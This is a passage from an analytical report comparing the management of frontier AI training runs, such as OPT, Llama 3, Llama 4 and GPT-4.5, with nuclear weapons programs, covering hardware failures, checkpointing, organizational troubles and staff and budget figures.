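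Lambert draws on his own experience and on private conversations with leaders at frontier companies. Outsiders can't check those conversations, and he doesn't measure how much harm these failures do. But similar reporting failures hurt Iraq's nuclear program.

In the example of the ten decisions, suppose the poor team still has a 70 percent chance of getting a decision right on each attempt, but its staff report only half of the failures that their trials expose. The team retries the decisions reported as failures and builds the unreported failures into the product. Each decision then ends up right about 82 percent of the time (0.7/0.85), and all ten are right only about 14 percent of the time. Cheap trials therefore raise the team's chance of success from 3 percent to about 14 percent, but full reporting would make success certain.

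Mistakes do less damage in real AI projects than in this example, because a model usually still works even if a few of the decisions made in building it were wrong. Customers and independent testers will also find faults that staff concealed, but only after the developer has paid for the training run.

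## What does one very large training run demand?

Small experiments help a developer plan its main pretraining run, but they can't fully reproduce it. Thousands of chips have to work on a single model for weeks or months, and they depend on one another so closely that one broken chip can stop them all.

### How thousands of chips train one model

Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, far too many to fit on one chip. According to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company trained it on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta combined four methods of dividing the work among the chips, which engineers call types of "parallelism".

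Tensor parallelism splits each large matrix of weights among several chips, which each do part of the same multiplication. Pipeline parallelism gives different chips different layers of the model, so text passes from one group to the next. Data parallelism runs many copies of this arrangement side by side, each on different text. Context parallelism divides a single long text among chips, and Meta needed it only late in training. In one configuration, 8 chips shared each matrix, 16 groups of layers formed each pipeline and 128 copies ran at once, using all 16,384 chips (8 × 16 × 128).

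In each training step of that configuration, the 128 copies together read 16 million tokens, and each copy works out how the weights should change. The chips then exchange these corrections and add them up, so every copy starts the next step with the same weights. Engineers call this synchronous training. No copy can move on until the slowest has finished, so one slow chip can hold up thousands of others. If a chip breaks, a person or a program has to replace the machine. Every chip then reloads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since it was saved.

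Because the chips work in step, they also strain the electricity supply. When they all pause or start together, the site's power use can fall or jump by tens of megawatts.

### From manual restarts to automatic recovery

Meta had earlier trained a large model with much less automation. In November 2021 a small team began OPT-175B, an attempt to match GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced the year before. Susan Zhang names nine other members of the team in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. The team used 992 chips in Microsoft's cloud, and its on-call engineers kept a logbook that ran to 114 pages.

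Hardware faults forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months, Zhang, Roller and colleagues reported in *OPT* (2022). Each time, the engineers paused training, tested the machines, removed the bad ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They took more than 100 machines out of service and estimate from this that the run also restarted automatically at least 70 times. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), reports over 40 interruptions in one two-week period.

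Training was also unstable. At times the model's errors rose instead of falling, which engineers call divergence. The team learned to go back to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate. It also tried a different optimizer mid-run, but switched back when progress stalled.

Glenn Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimates from the total calculation performed that the run was making progress only 52 to 59 percent of the time. Even so, the model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 language tests. The team's task was easier because it had largely copied GPT-3's published settings, but the run still shows that a developer can lose nearly half its computing time and finish with a usable model.

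During 54 days of Llama 3's pretraining, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and 47 planned ones. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 percent of the unexpected ones. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training.

Hardware failures forced OPT's training to restart about every 14 hours, while unexpected interruptions hit Llama 3's about every three. Meta still lost a much smaller share of its time on Llama 3. Much of the improvement came from faster recovery, because Meta shortened restarts and built tools that quickly found the chip responsible for a stall. The rest came at least partly from Llama 3's training being far more stable than OPT's.

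Other companies have built similar systems. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, kept a training job on 9,600 chips doing useful work up to 97 percent of the time for three months, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Over another three-month period, its software identified 38,236 explicit failures across the company's training jobs and 5,948 implicit ones, which are harder to detect.

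ByteDance's engineers keep changing data and code during a long run, and the designers of its training software treat mistakes as inevitable. The software can therefore return to an earlier version of the code when a change causes trouble. It also holds some changes until a failure forces a restart anyway. Such software would also help a developer with careless engineers, as long as competent people had built it.

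### How often should a run save its work?

Llama 3's figures give an average time between unexpected interruptions of

54 × 24 / 419 ≈ 3.1 hours

Multiplying by 16,384 chips gives one failure per roughly 50,700 chip-hours, or nearly six years of a single chip's work. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses a similar figure of 50,000 hours. At either rate, an individual chip rarely fails, but a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every half hour.

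Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work that a failure destroys, but each save takes time too. Let s be the time needed to save, t the time between saves and M the average time between failures. The share of time lost is approximately

s/t + t/(2M)

The first term is the cost of saving. The second is the cost of repeating work, since a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

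t = √(2sM)

The results for a one-minute save are as follows.

| Chips | Time between failures | Best time between saves | Time lost to saving and repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 49 hours | 77 minutes | 3% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 26% |

A one-minute pause for each save is realistic for a very large model. *SPARe* (2026) uses that figure to simulate training a model with 10 trillion parameters. Meta's pauses for Llama 3 must have been shorter, because one-minute saves alone would have used up the whole 10 percent, leaving no time for restarts.

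Clusters also differ in reliability. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips, about a sixth of the time that Llama 3's failure rate implies. The table is therefore a better guide to how losses grow with size than to what any particular developer will lose.

### Training on 100,000 chips

The calculation leaves out restart time, which is the larger problem. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's attempt to move from about 32,000 chips to about 100,000. Meta kept training going 95 to 97 percent of the time on 32,000 chips. On 100,000, it estimated a failure every 18 minutes and needed up to 10 minutes to recover from each. When recovery takes the full 10 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, are left for useful work.

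The larger cluster failed more often than its size alone would predict. On the smaller cluster, Meta had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, 100,000 chips, with eight per server, would have a failure about every 50 minutes. Either the larger cluster was less reliable or larger jobs fail in additional ways.

Restarts also take longer as a cluster grows, because the chips have to reconnect with one another. Reconnecting took 17 seconds on 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Even that speed required skill, since Meta had modified Nvidia's communication software to achieve it. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case where reconnecting took 1,000 seconds on only 2,048 chips.

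Engineers can reduce these losses by keeping checkpoints in the machines' memory, which is much faster than writing them to a storage system. If each save paused training for only five seconds, the 26 percent loss would fall to about 7 percent. Epoch AI concludes that storing checkpoints in the chips' memory would allow training on millions of chips. Engineers can also keep spare servers ready, which saves Meta up to five minutes of waiting for replacements.

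Salpekar and colleagues went further and avoided restarting every chip when one failed. They divided about 98,000 chips into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model. If a chip fails, only its group shuts down. The other 11 pause briefly, then continue. Once repaired, the group copies the current weights from a healthy one and rejoins. When they deliberately shut down one group, the others stopped for about three minutes. From this they calculated that useful training time would rise from 44 to 80 percent.

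The evidence for that figure comes from one short trial. Two unexpected software problems each added 45 seconds to the pause, and the researchers expect fixing them to halve the pause. They also had to check whether losing a group occasionally would make the model worse. They had the resources to test this only on 256 chips, where it made no significant difference.

Before its large cluster was ready, Meta rehearsed some of the engineering cheaply by simulating 100,000 AI chips on ordinary computer processors. The simulation showed that the groups of chips would take nine seconds to agree on which groups were healthy. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later performed the same way.

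| Run (year reported) | Chips | Average time between interruptions | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022) | 992 | 14 hours | 52–59% |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | Over 90% |
| Meta's recurring job (2026) | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, restarting every chip (2026, estimate) | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, restarting one group (2026, estimate) | About 98,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |

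The figures for OPT and Meta's 32,000-chip job are calculated from the reported totals, and the sources measure useful time in slightly different ways.

Automation works best when a machine clearly fails, but in silent data corruption, a faulty chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. On Meta's 32,000-chip job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from such numerical faults to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, the only sign was a sudden jump in 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it was training Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

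### GPT-4.5

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of a frontier run in 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly interviewed three of the people who built GPT-4.5: Alex Paino, Amin Tootoonchian and Daniel Selsam. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations, the project began about two years earlier, when OpenAI knew that a big new cluster was coming. The team worked for about a year before training started. For the last six to nine months of that year, specialists in machine learning and computing systems designed the model together. The project took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

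This preparation included what the team called "very large de-risking runs", according to the excerpts Lockwood published in *GPT 4.5*. Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explained that no single cluster had enough chips, so the company had to train across several. He thought the software behind GPT-4 could not have done this, and that even the new system was at the edge of what his team could keep up with.

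OpenAI started the run with unresolved problems because fixing everything first would have delayed it too long. Failures were frequent early on, partly because the hardware was new, and became rarer as engineers learned its weaknesses. At one point the status tracker showed an estimated training time of about two years. Fixes made during the run reduced this to a manageable length.

One fault crashed the run only once in every hundred or thousand steps, and its symptoms had so little in common that it looked like several faults. The engineers voted on the most likely cause, and the fewest votes went to the correct one, a bug in how PyTorch, the free software that most AI developers use, adds up numbers. OpenAI had written its own code for most operations but used PyTorch for a few rare ones, which exposed a bug that most users never encountered. Fixing it removed all the symptoms. Weights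 & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* adds that the bug had caused silent errors.

Tootoonchian said that such a rare crash would have been easy to dismiss, and that his team made a habit of not doing so. Automatic restarts make crashes even easier to dismiss, because the run continues whether or not anyone finds the cause. A manager who cared only about the completion date might tell engineers to ignore the crashes, and would then miss the silent errors too.

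A team can also make the opposite mistake and stop a run that would have recovered. A member of the team said that things that looked really bad turned out to be fine about half the time. In Interconnects, Lambert advises leaders to expect failed training runs and not to overreact to them. A team can't rely entirely on checklists or software to decide when to stop a run that is using tens of thousands of chips.

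The participants were describing their own company's success, so they had reason to present its problems as ones good engineers overcame. They also said users liked GPT-4.5 more than they had expected. But Lockwood considers the model not worth its cost, since OpenAI charged $75 per million tokens read, 15 times as much as for GPT-4o.

Repeating an old achievement takes far fewer people. Paino estimated that OpenAI could now retrain GPT-4 with five to ten people (Windows Central, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*). He had some evidence, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's ability, with a much smaller team and many of the methods developed for GPT-4.5.

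But those five to ten people would have OpenAI's code, data and tested clusters, along with years of experience with what goes wrong. Paino's estimate shows how much an organization can build into its tools, but it doesn't show that ten newcomers with the same number of chips could do the same.

### What can a developer buy?

A developer can buy or download most of what a modest run requires. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes how one team trained a model with 65 billion parameters on 480 chips. Hardware failed almost every week, and the team swapped in one of four spare servers and restarted from the last checkpoint. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes how another team used Nvidia's published software to train models on a brand-new shared cluster. That team also had frequent hardware trouble and sometimes had to queue behind other users, but it finished a model with 7 billion parameters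 after 49 days of effective training.

Guidance is also easy to find. Meta published the OPT logbook and code. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of course slides, covers checkpoints, failures and automatic restarts, with lessons from runs on the laboratory's supercomputers. The course is for people who know how to use such machines but may be new to training language models.

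Renting chips spares a developer from building a data centre, but it can hide information that engineers need. The developers of Falcon-180B rented 4,096 chips from a cloud company. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) explains that each restart gave them a new, anonymous selection of machines. They couldn't record which ones had caused trouble, so they had to test the chips each time. Meta checks its research machines every five minutes and connects the results to the software that assigns jobs. Lockwood, in *Revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters*, thinks this is harder for developers who rent, because another company runs the hardware.

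Hiring experienced staff is the most useful way to spend money on a larger run. They can bring methods that took Meta or OpenAI years to develop. In Meta's paper on 100,000 chips, two contributors list other AI companies as their employers. A company that hires experienced staff still has to give them authority over the run and listen when they report a problem.

Each developer has to learn the rest for itself, because no supplier can tell it in advance which of its machines are faulty or how its code will behave on a new generation of chips. This takes more effort as the run grows. Even Meta was still working out the basic method at 100,000 chips in 2026.

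Managing a training run poorly usually wastes computing time but doesn't ruin the model. If one team trains usefully 90 percent of the time and another only 55 percent, roughly the figure for OPT, the second needs about 1.6 times as long. An enrichment plant also has to keep many delicate machines running for months, but its operator must build or smuggle in a replacement for any centrifuge it wrecks, whereas an AI developer can swap in a spare server and reload a file. This comparison may make AI training look easier than it is, because failed runs are seldom written up.

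A follower can avoid much of the difficulty with a smaller run, as Moonshot did when it matched Grok 4. At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster the size of Ai2's for Olmo 3 would break down about once every two days, which a few competent engineers could handle by hand. But a developer that wants to train the largest model in the world needs an organization that can recover from several failures an hour.

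## Have rich AI developers failed because they were badly run?

Meta, Google and xAI could buy more chips than almost any other developer and outbid most employers for engineers. Yet each has fallen behind at some point or gained less from its chips than its rivals did. Lack of money can't easily explain that, so these companies are a good test of how much management matters in AI.

### One model, many teams

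The failures that Lambert describes in Interconnects come largely from having to combine everyone's work in one model. Big companies can often let their teams build separate products, but everyone who works on a language model is changing the same set of weights. Data that improves the model's coding may make its writing worse, so somebody has to decide which data to include. Lambert thinks a company can easily add people to collect data or write tests, but can't expand the small group that makes the final decisions about data and design.

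Senior managers make fights over territory worse if they delay a release to include results from their own staff. But Lambert concedes that a technical choice imposed against the evidence sometimes works out, because so many techniques still bring improvements.

Hymans blames similar interference for failed bomb programs, but he usually traces it to an overbearing ruler, while Lambert thinks politics grows in any large team. One of Lambert's readers suggested that the problem might ease if teams could train parts of a model separately and combine them later.

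Lambert helped lead Tülu 3, which used about ten tests. Frontier companies, which he knows mostly from private conversations, use hundreds. He also judges their management partly by how quickly they release good models, so their success isn't independent evidence that good management works. His doubts about Meta are stronger evidence, because he published them shortly before Llama 4 came out.

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

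Meta's Llama 3 led the open-weight models in 2024. Its successor, Llama 4, drew wide criticism when the first two models appeared in April 2025. A third, much larger model, Behemoth, had served as the teacher for the other two. It used 288 billion parameters per token, according to *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025).

Meta never released Behemoth. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Meta had moved the model's release from April to June and then to "fall or later". Engineers were struggling to improve it enough, according to The Decoder, and senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4.

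Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) give the fullest explanation in *Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They believe poor coordination, a change of data and two design choices ruined the run.

One of the design choices changed attention, the process by which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones. A text of n tokens contains about n²/2 such pairs, so long texts take a lot of computation and memory. Meta reduced both by dividing the text into chunks and, in most layers, relating tokens only within a chunk. With chunks of c tokens, the number of pairs falls to about nc/2, so a text of 32,000 tokens in chunks of 8,000 has 128 million pairs instead of 512 million. But in those layers the first token of a chunk can't draw on anything before it, so a model that reasons at length may lose track of its earlier steps. Patel and colleagues think Meta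 missed this partly because it lacked proper tests for long texts.

The other choice concerned Behemoth's "experts", components that each process only some of the tokens. Most developers send each token to a few experts chosen for it. Meta instead had each expert choose a fixed number of tokens, which spreads the work evenly across the chips. During training, experts might choose from 128,000 tokens at a time, but a finished model writes one token at a time for each user, which leaves the experts very few to choose from. Meta switched to the usual method partway through the run, and Patel and colleagues believe this left the model noticeably worse than if Meta had used that method from the start.

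Meta also switched during the run from public data to text from its own web crawler, and struggled to clean that text because it had not tried the process on that scale. Researchers were pursuing competing ideas, and no leader chose between them. Some design choices went into the model without proper testing.

Well-run companies make technical mistakes too. Patel and colleagues describe one from OpenAI's work on GPT-4.5. The company tested the model on private company code, which should not have been in its training data, and the results looked very promising. Staff then found that parts of this code came from public sources, so the model was reproducing code it had memorized. The stronger sign of bad management at Meta is that several untested choices ended up in the same expensive run, even though Meta had enough chips to try its form of attention on smaller models first.

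This account rests on what the analysts believe happened, and Meta has not confirmed it. It is also easier to find fault with a gamble after it has failed. Some critics quoted at the time instead blamed the failure on large models having stopped improving. Later models, including Meta's own, have made that implausible.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, pointed to dishonest reporting. In a January 2026 interview, he said the team had used different versions of Llama 4 for different tests to get better results, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he had long doubted that language models were the right approach and had left to start his own company.

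### Meta starts again

Zuckerberg sought outside advice within weeks of the Llama 4 release. He called Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, according to Witman (2026) in *A 44-minute call and a memo*. Two days later Wang sent him a memo recommending a small number of very talented people and a willingness to start from scratch. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale and made Wang its chief AI officer, according to Fortune (2026).

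Meta then tried to hire the best researchers from its rivals, typically offering $200 million over four years. Three such salaries would exceed MiniMax's annual spending on research and development compute. Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge* describes the resulting group, TBD Lab, which has about 100 researchers, unusual autonomy and its own secure area at Meta's headquarters. Lambert had recommended a similar arrangement, with a small core team working in one place and shielded from the company's other goals.

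The rest of Meta was less stable. ETCentric's *Meta Restructures AI Ops in Wake of Llama 4 Behemoth Delay* reports that the company had already split its AI group in two after the delay. Meta reorganized again in August 2025 and March 2026. In May 2026 it announced about 8,000 layoffs and moved about 7,000 other employees into AI roles. Many people in its chip division told SemiAnalysis that nobody knew which group was responsible for what. So Meta seems to have improved its models by protecting one laboratory, much as Nie Rongzhen protected China's bomb program, without first fixing the whole organization.

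The laboratory had troubles too. Ruoming Pang, a senior hire from Apple, left for OpenAI after seven months. The laboratory struggled to write entirely new training software, and people familiar with the project told the Financial Times that its first model, Muse Spark, used some of Llama 4's code and data. Wang annoyed some of the staff who had worked on Llama when he suggested that his team had built the model from scratch.

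Meta postponed its new models because they fell short of rivals, according to a New York Times report cited in Peers's *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market*. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026. It scored 39.9 percent on a very hard academic exam, close to the 44.7 percent of Google's best model (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but Alexandr Wang acknowledged that it was behind in coding. In June he told an audience that it was "not at the tier of the leading frontier models" (Observer, *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta's Muse Spark as an 'Appetizer'*, 2026).

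Meta's models improved quickly after that. Muse Spark scored 43 on Artificial Analysis's general index in April, and its third version scored 54 about four months later, according to OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*. The best model at that time scored 61. In October, Meta released Muse Wonder Full, which scored 56 on a revised version of the index. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 58, and OpenAI's and Google's flagship models both scored 53, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*.

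By this measure, Meta had caught up about 18 months after Llama 4. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) puts the time at 14 months, counting from the start of the overhaul. Both figures depend heavily on one index. When *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) was published, it was still unclear whether Meta's other claims would hold up in independent tests.

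The recovery doesn't show how much of the original failure was due to management, because Meta changed nearly everything at once. It had new leaders and researchers, and it trained Muse Wonder at a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt. It had also used other developers' open models, including Chinese ones, to train Muse Spark.

### Google after Bard

Google had the researchers who invented the transformer and its own AI chips, but OpenAI's ChatGPT still caught it unprepared. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 with a demonstration that contained an error about a space telescope. Two months later it merged its rival AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

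The first Gemini models followed in December 2023, and Google claimed that the largest beat GPT-4 on most tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more clearly among the world's best models when it appeared in March 2025. Google therefore took between ten months and about two years to recover, depending on which model marks the recovery. Lambert thinks Google took the longest of the leading developers to get its organization right, and he mentions its reorganizations and muddled launches.

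The merger probably helped, because it stopped two groups within Google from competing for chips and talent. But Google's slow start may have been partly deliberate, the result of choosing the wrong goal rather than managing its staff badly. Patel and colleagues argue that Google and Meta both concentrated on using AI to improve products that already made money because, unlike OpenAI, neither needed chatbots to survive.

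### DeepSeek and xAI

DeepSeek gave its researchers much more freedom. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it from his hedge fund, so it had no outside investors pressing for products. In a 2024 interview, Liang said staff could use the company's chips without asking permission and he assigned more people and chips to an idea once it looked promising.

His example was multi-head latent attention, which began as one young researcher's idea and took a team several months to develop. Epoch AI counts it among DeepSeek's notable innovations. Like Behemoth's chunks, it was meant to reduce the computing resources needed to handle long texts. It stores a compressed record of every earlier token, so the model can still draw on the whole text. If Patel and colleagues are right about Behemoth, the two companies sought similar savings, but DeepSeek tested its method much more thoroughly.

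Liang was describing his own company, and DeepSeek may also have had unusually good researchers. Its autonomy also did not protect it completely. Press reports in August 2025 said that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that it returned to Nvidia chips after repeated failures. If those reports are right, political pressure on a technical choice delayed even a well-run developer.

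Elon Musk ran xAI very differently, pushing it hard from the top. The company says it built its first data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days. According to Patel and colleagues, this speed impressed Meta enough that it started putting chips in tents without backup generators. When Hussein Kamel gave his engineers 45 days to build a centrifuge, the rotor broke. But they were still learning how to build centrifuges, while xAI was installing machines that its suppliers already knew how to make.

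The same pressure seems to have helped xAI's research less. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. By March 2026 most of Musk's co-founders had left, and Musk said xAI had not been built right the first time and needed rebuilding. Even so, Grok 4.5 scored 54 that summer, matching the third version of Muse Spark. Harsh management may have wasted a lot of xAI's compute, but the company still got close to the frontier.

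### How much of the delay was management?

Even if poor management caused all of the delay at Meta and Google, it set them back only a year or two. Among the states that built a bomb, those with weaker institutions took about ten years longer on average, and other states never finished.

Compute is the main competing explanation. Epoch AI considers it the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and Patel and colleagues describe the old Meta as having too few chips per researcher because most of its spending supported its core business. That may help explain why Meta fell behind OpenAI, but not why it fell behind DeepSeek, which had far fewer chips. Bad luck with technical bets could explain Behemoth's problems, but this explanation is weaker if Meta skipped the trials. Management probably explains a substantial part of Meta's delay, but nobody has measured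 how much.

Four companies are a very small sample, and it leaves out those that stopped competing at the frontier. Inflection, an American startup, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and gave up on frontier models the next year, when Microsoft hired most of its staff. Apple, which is richer than Meta, announced in January 2026 that it would base its next models on Google's Gemini. Apple had spent far less on data centres than its rivals, so its failure wasn't necessarily due to bad management. Unlike Libya, which could not buy finished warheads, Apple could license a model from a competitor.

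Competition also helped these companies correct their mistakes. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he is about as hard to remove as a ruler. But customers and rivals made Llama 4's weakness obvious within days, so nobody could hide it from him the way Saddam Hussein's scientists hid their delays. Zuckerberg then chose Wang, an outsider with little research experience. But Russ Salakhutdinov, formerly a vice-president of AI research at Meta, told the Financial Times that Wang "knows what he doesn't know" and listens.

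Staff who disliked working for Wang could leave, and Meta could replace them. In August 2026 it hired Luke Metz, who had gone from OpenAI to the startup Thinking Machines and back within about two years (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). A few weeks later Meta lost Andrew Tulloch, who had put off leaving until the company launched its new models and assistant, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). A government laboratory under a ruler like Saddam would find it much harder to replace staff, because few people who could work at OpenAI would take a job where they might be imprisoned for a failed training run.

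## How do the staff and budgets of AI labs compare with those of nuclear weapons programs?

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026). The Manhattan Project's workforce was more than 20 times as large, but the two headcounts cover different amounts of work because the project had to produce its own uranium and plutonium, while Anthropic pays other companies for its chips.

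The available figures also vary in quality. Anthropic had to disclose its staff and costs when it registered to sell shares, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down its spending on compute. MiniMax disclosed its headcount in the prospectus for its stock market listing. OpenAI's headcount is a round number from Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). Alphabet doesn't report a separate headcount for Google DeepMind. DeepSeek doesn't publish accounts, so its figures are estimates from SemiAnalysis.

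Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the project's cost at the time, and TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* gives it in today's money. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) compares the cost with the size of the economy. The Institute for Science and International Security has published a history of South Africa's much smaller nuclear weapons program, based partly on interviews with its officials.

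| Organization | Measure | Figure | Date or period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Peak workforce | 125,310 | June 1944 | Wellerstein |
| Manhattan Project | Cost at the time | $1.89 billion | 1942 to 1945 | Brookings |
| Manhattan Project | Cost in today's dollars | About $36 billion | 2026 | TechRadar |
| Manhattan Project | Peak share of US GDP | 0.4% | 1944 | Berg and Ho |
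| South Africa, weapons work | Staff | About 100 | Early 1980s | Institute for Science and International Security |
| South Africa, weapons work | Staff | 300 | 1989 | Institute for Science and International Security |
| South Africa, weapons work | Yearly budget | About 10 million rand | Early 1980s | Institute for Science and International Security |
| South Africa, weapons work | Yearly budget | 20 to 25 million rand | Late 1980s | Institute for Science and International Security |
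| OpenAI | Staff | 4,000 | Reported October 2026 | Infobae |
| OpenAI | Research and development compute | $5 billion | 2024 | Denain and Wu |
| Anthropic | Staff | About 5,300 | September 30, 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | Personnel costs | $3.15 billion | January to June 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | All compute | $8.95 billion | January to June 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| Google DeepMind | Staff | No separate figure | | |
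| DeepSeek | Staff | About 150 | January 2025 | SemiAnalysis |
| DeepSeek | Servers | About $1.6 billion | Total by January 2025 | SemiAnalysis |
| MiniMax | Staff | 385 | September 2025 | MiniMax's prospectus |
| MiniMax | Research and development compute | $141 million | Late 2024 to late 2025 | Denain and Wu |

South Africa's figures cover only the organization that built the weapons. A separate state body enriched the uranium, and no total for both is available. The Institute for Science and International Security converts the budget of 10 million rand to about $2.9 million at the mid-1990s exchange rate. But the budget was closer to $10 million in the early 1980s, when the rand was worth roughly a dollar.

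### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into producing fissile material.

| Site or purpose | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mostly uranium enrichment) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos (design and assembly of the weapons) | $74 million | 4% |
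| Research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |

According to Brookings' figures, Oak Ridge's two largest enrichment plants each cost more than six times as much as Los Alamos. The plants used rival methods, and the government paid for both because nobody knew which would work. A later program could have spent much less by picking one good method, so the American total is a poor guide to what it needed. The Nth Country report, for example, put the cost of a small plutonium industry at about $60 million in the 1960s.

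Most of the workforce was at the production sites too. Los Alamos "barely registers" on the project's own employment graph, as Wellerstein puts it.

### Comparing a laboratory with a laboratory

An AI company that buys its chips is more like Los Alamos than the whole Manhattan Project. Los Alamos got its uranium and plutonium from Oak Ridge and Hanford, whose counterparts in AI are chip makers, power companies and the builders of data centres.

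Anthropic seems to have about as many technical staff as Los Alamos did. Los Alamos had about 3,000 by 1945. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that 56 percent of Anthropic's employees are technical, which would also be about 3,000 people if that share still held in September.

The laboratories' budgets are much less alike. Los Alamos's 4 percent of the total comes to about $1.4 billion in today's money for the entire war. Anthropic spent $4.8 billion on personnel in the first nine months of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Nearly two-thirds of its personnel spending in the latest quarter was stock. At about $600 million a quarter, the cash portion alone would exceed Los Alamos's entire wartime cost in about seven months.

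Much of this difference reflects the cost of hiring engineers, and is weak evidence of how much work they have to coordinate. OpenAI's British company employed an average of 110 people in 2025 at a cost of about £2.3 million each, according to its accounts (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). A government could staff a laboratory of the same size for far less if scientists were willing to work there for ordinary salaries.

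Los Alamos did not pay for its uranium, so its budget has no counterpart to Anthropic's compute bill. Anthropic's compute and personnel costs for the first half of 2026 total about $12.1 billion, of which compute is 74 percent. Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the Manhattan Project's enriched uranium and plutonium, accounted for 84 percent of its spending. In both fields, the scarce physical input costs much more than the people who turn it into the final product.

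Anthropic spent $2.4 billion of that compute bill on serving paying customers, not on building models. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of its models, but Anthropic doesn't publish how much went to each.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The most quoted budget in AI is far smaller than any of these. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by a single chip. It assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

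2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

The work would have taken about 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. The company said its cost figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out failed runs, salaries and hardware purchases.

Rough arithmetic suggests the size of these omissions. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, excluding the network and building they need. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year. At those rates, 150 employees would cost $15 million to $30 million a year, and senior staff presumably earn more.

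The best guide to the cost of experiments is Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs took between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of research and development compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If V3's final run took a similar share, all the compute used to develop it would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This figure can't simply be added to the cost of the hardware, because rental prices already include part of that cost.

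In its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek later gave an even smaller figure for R1 of $294,000, again at $2 per GPU-hour. That covers only the further training that turned V3 into R1, so the two models together cost about $5.87 million by DeepSeek's method. Epoch AI considers many of the claims about R1's low cost overstated.

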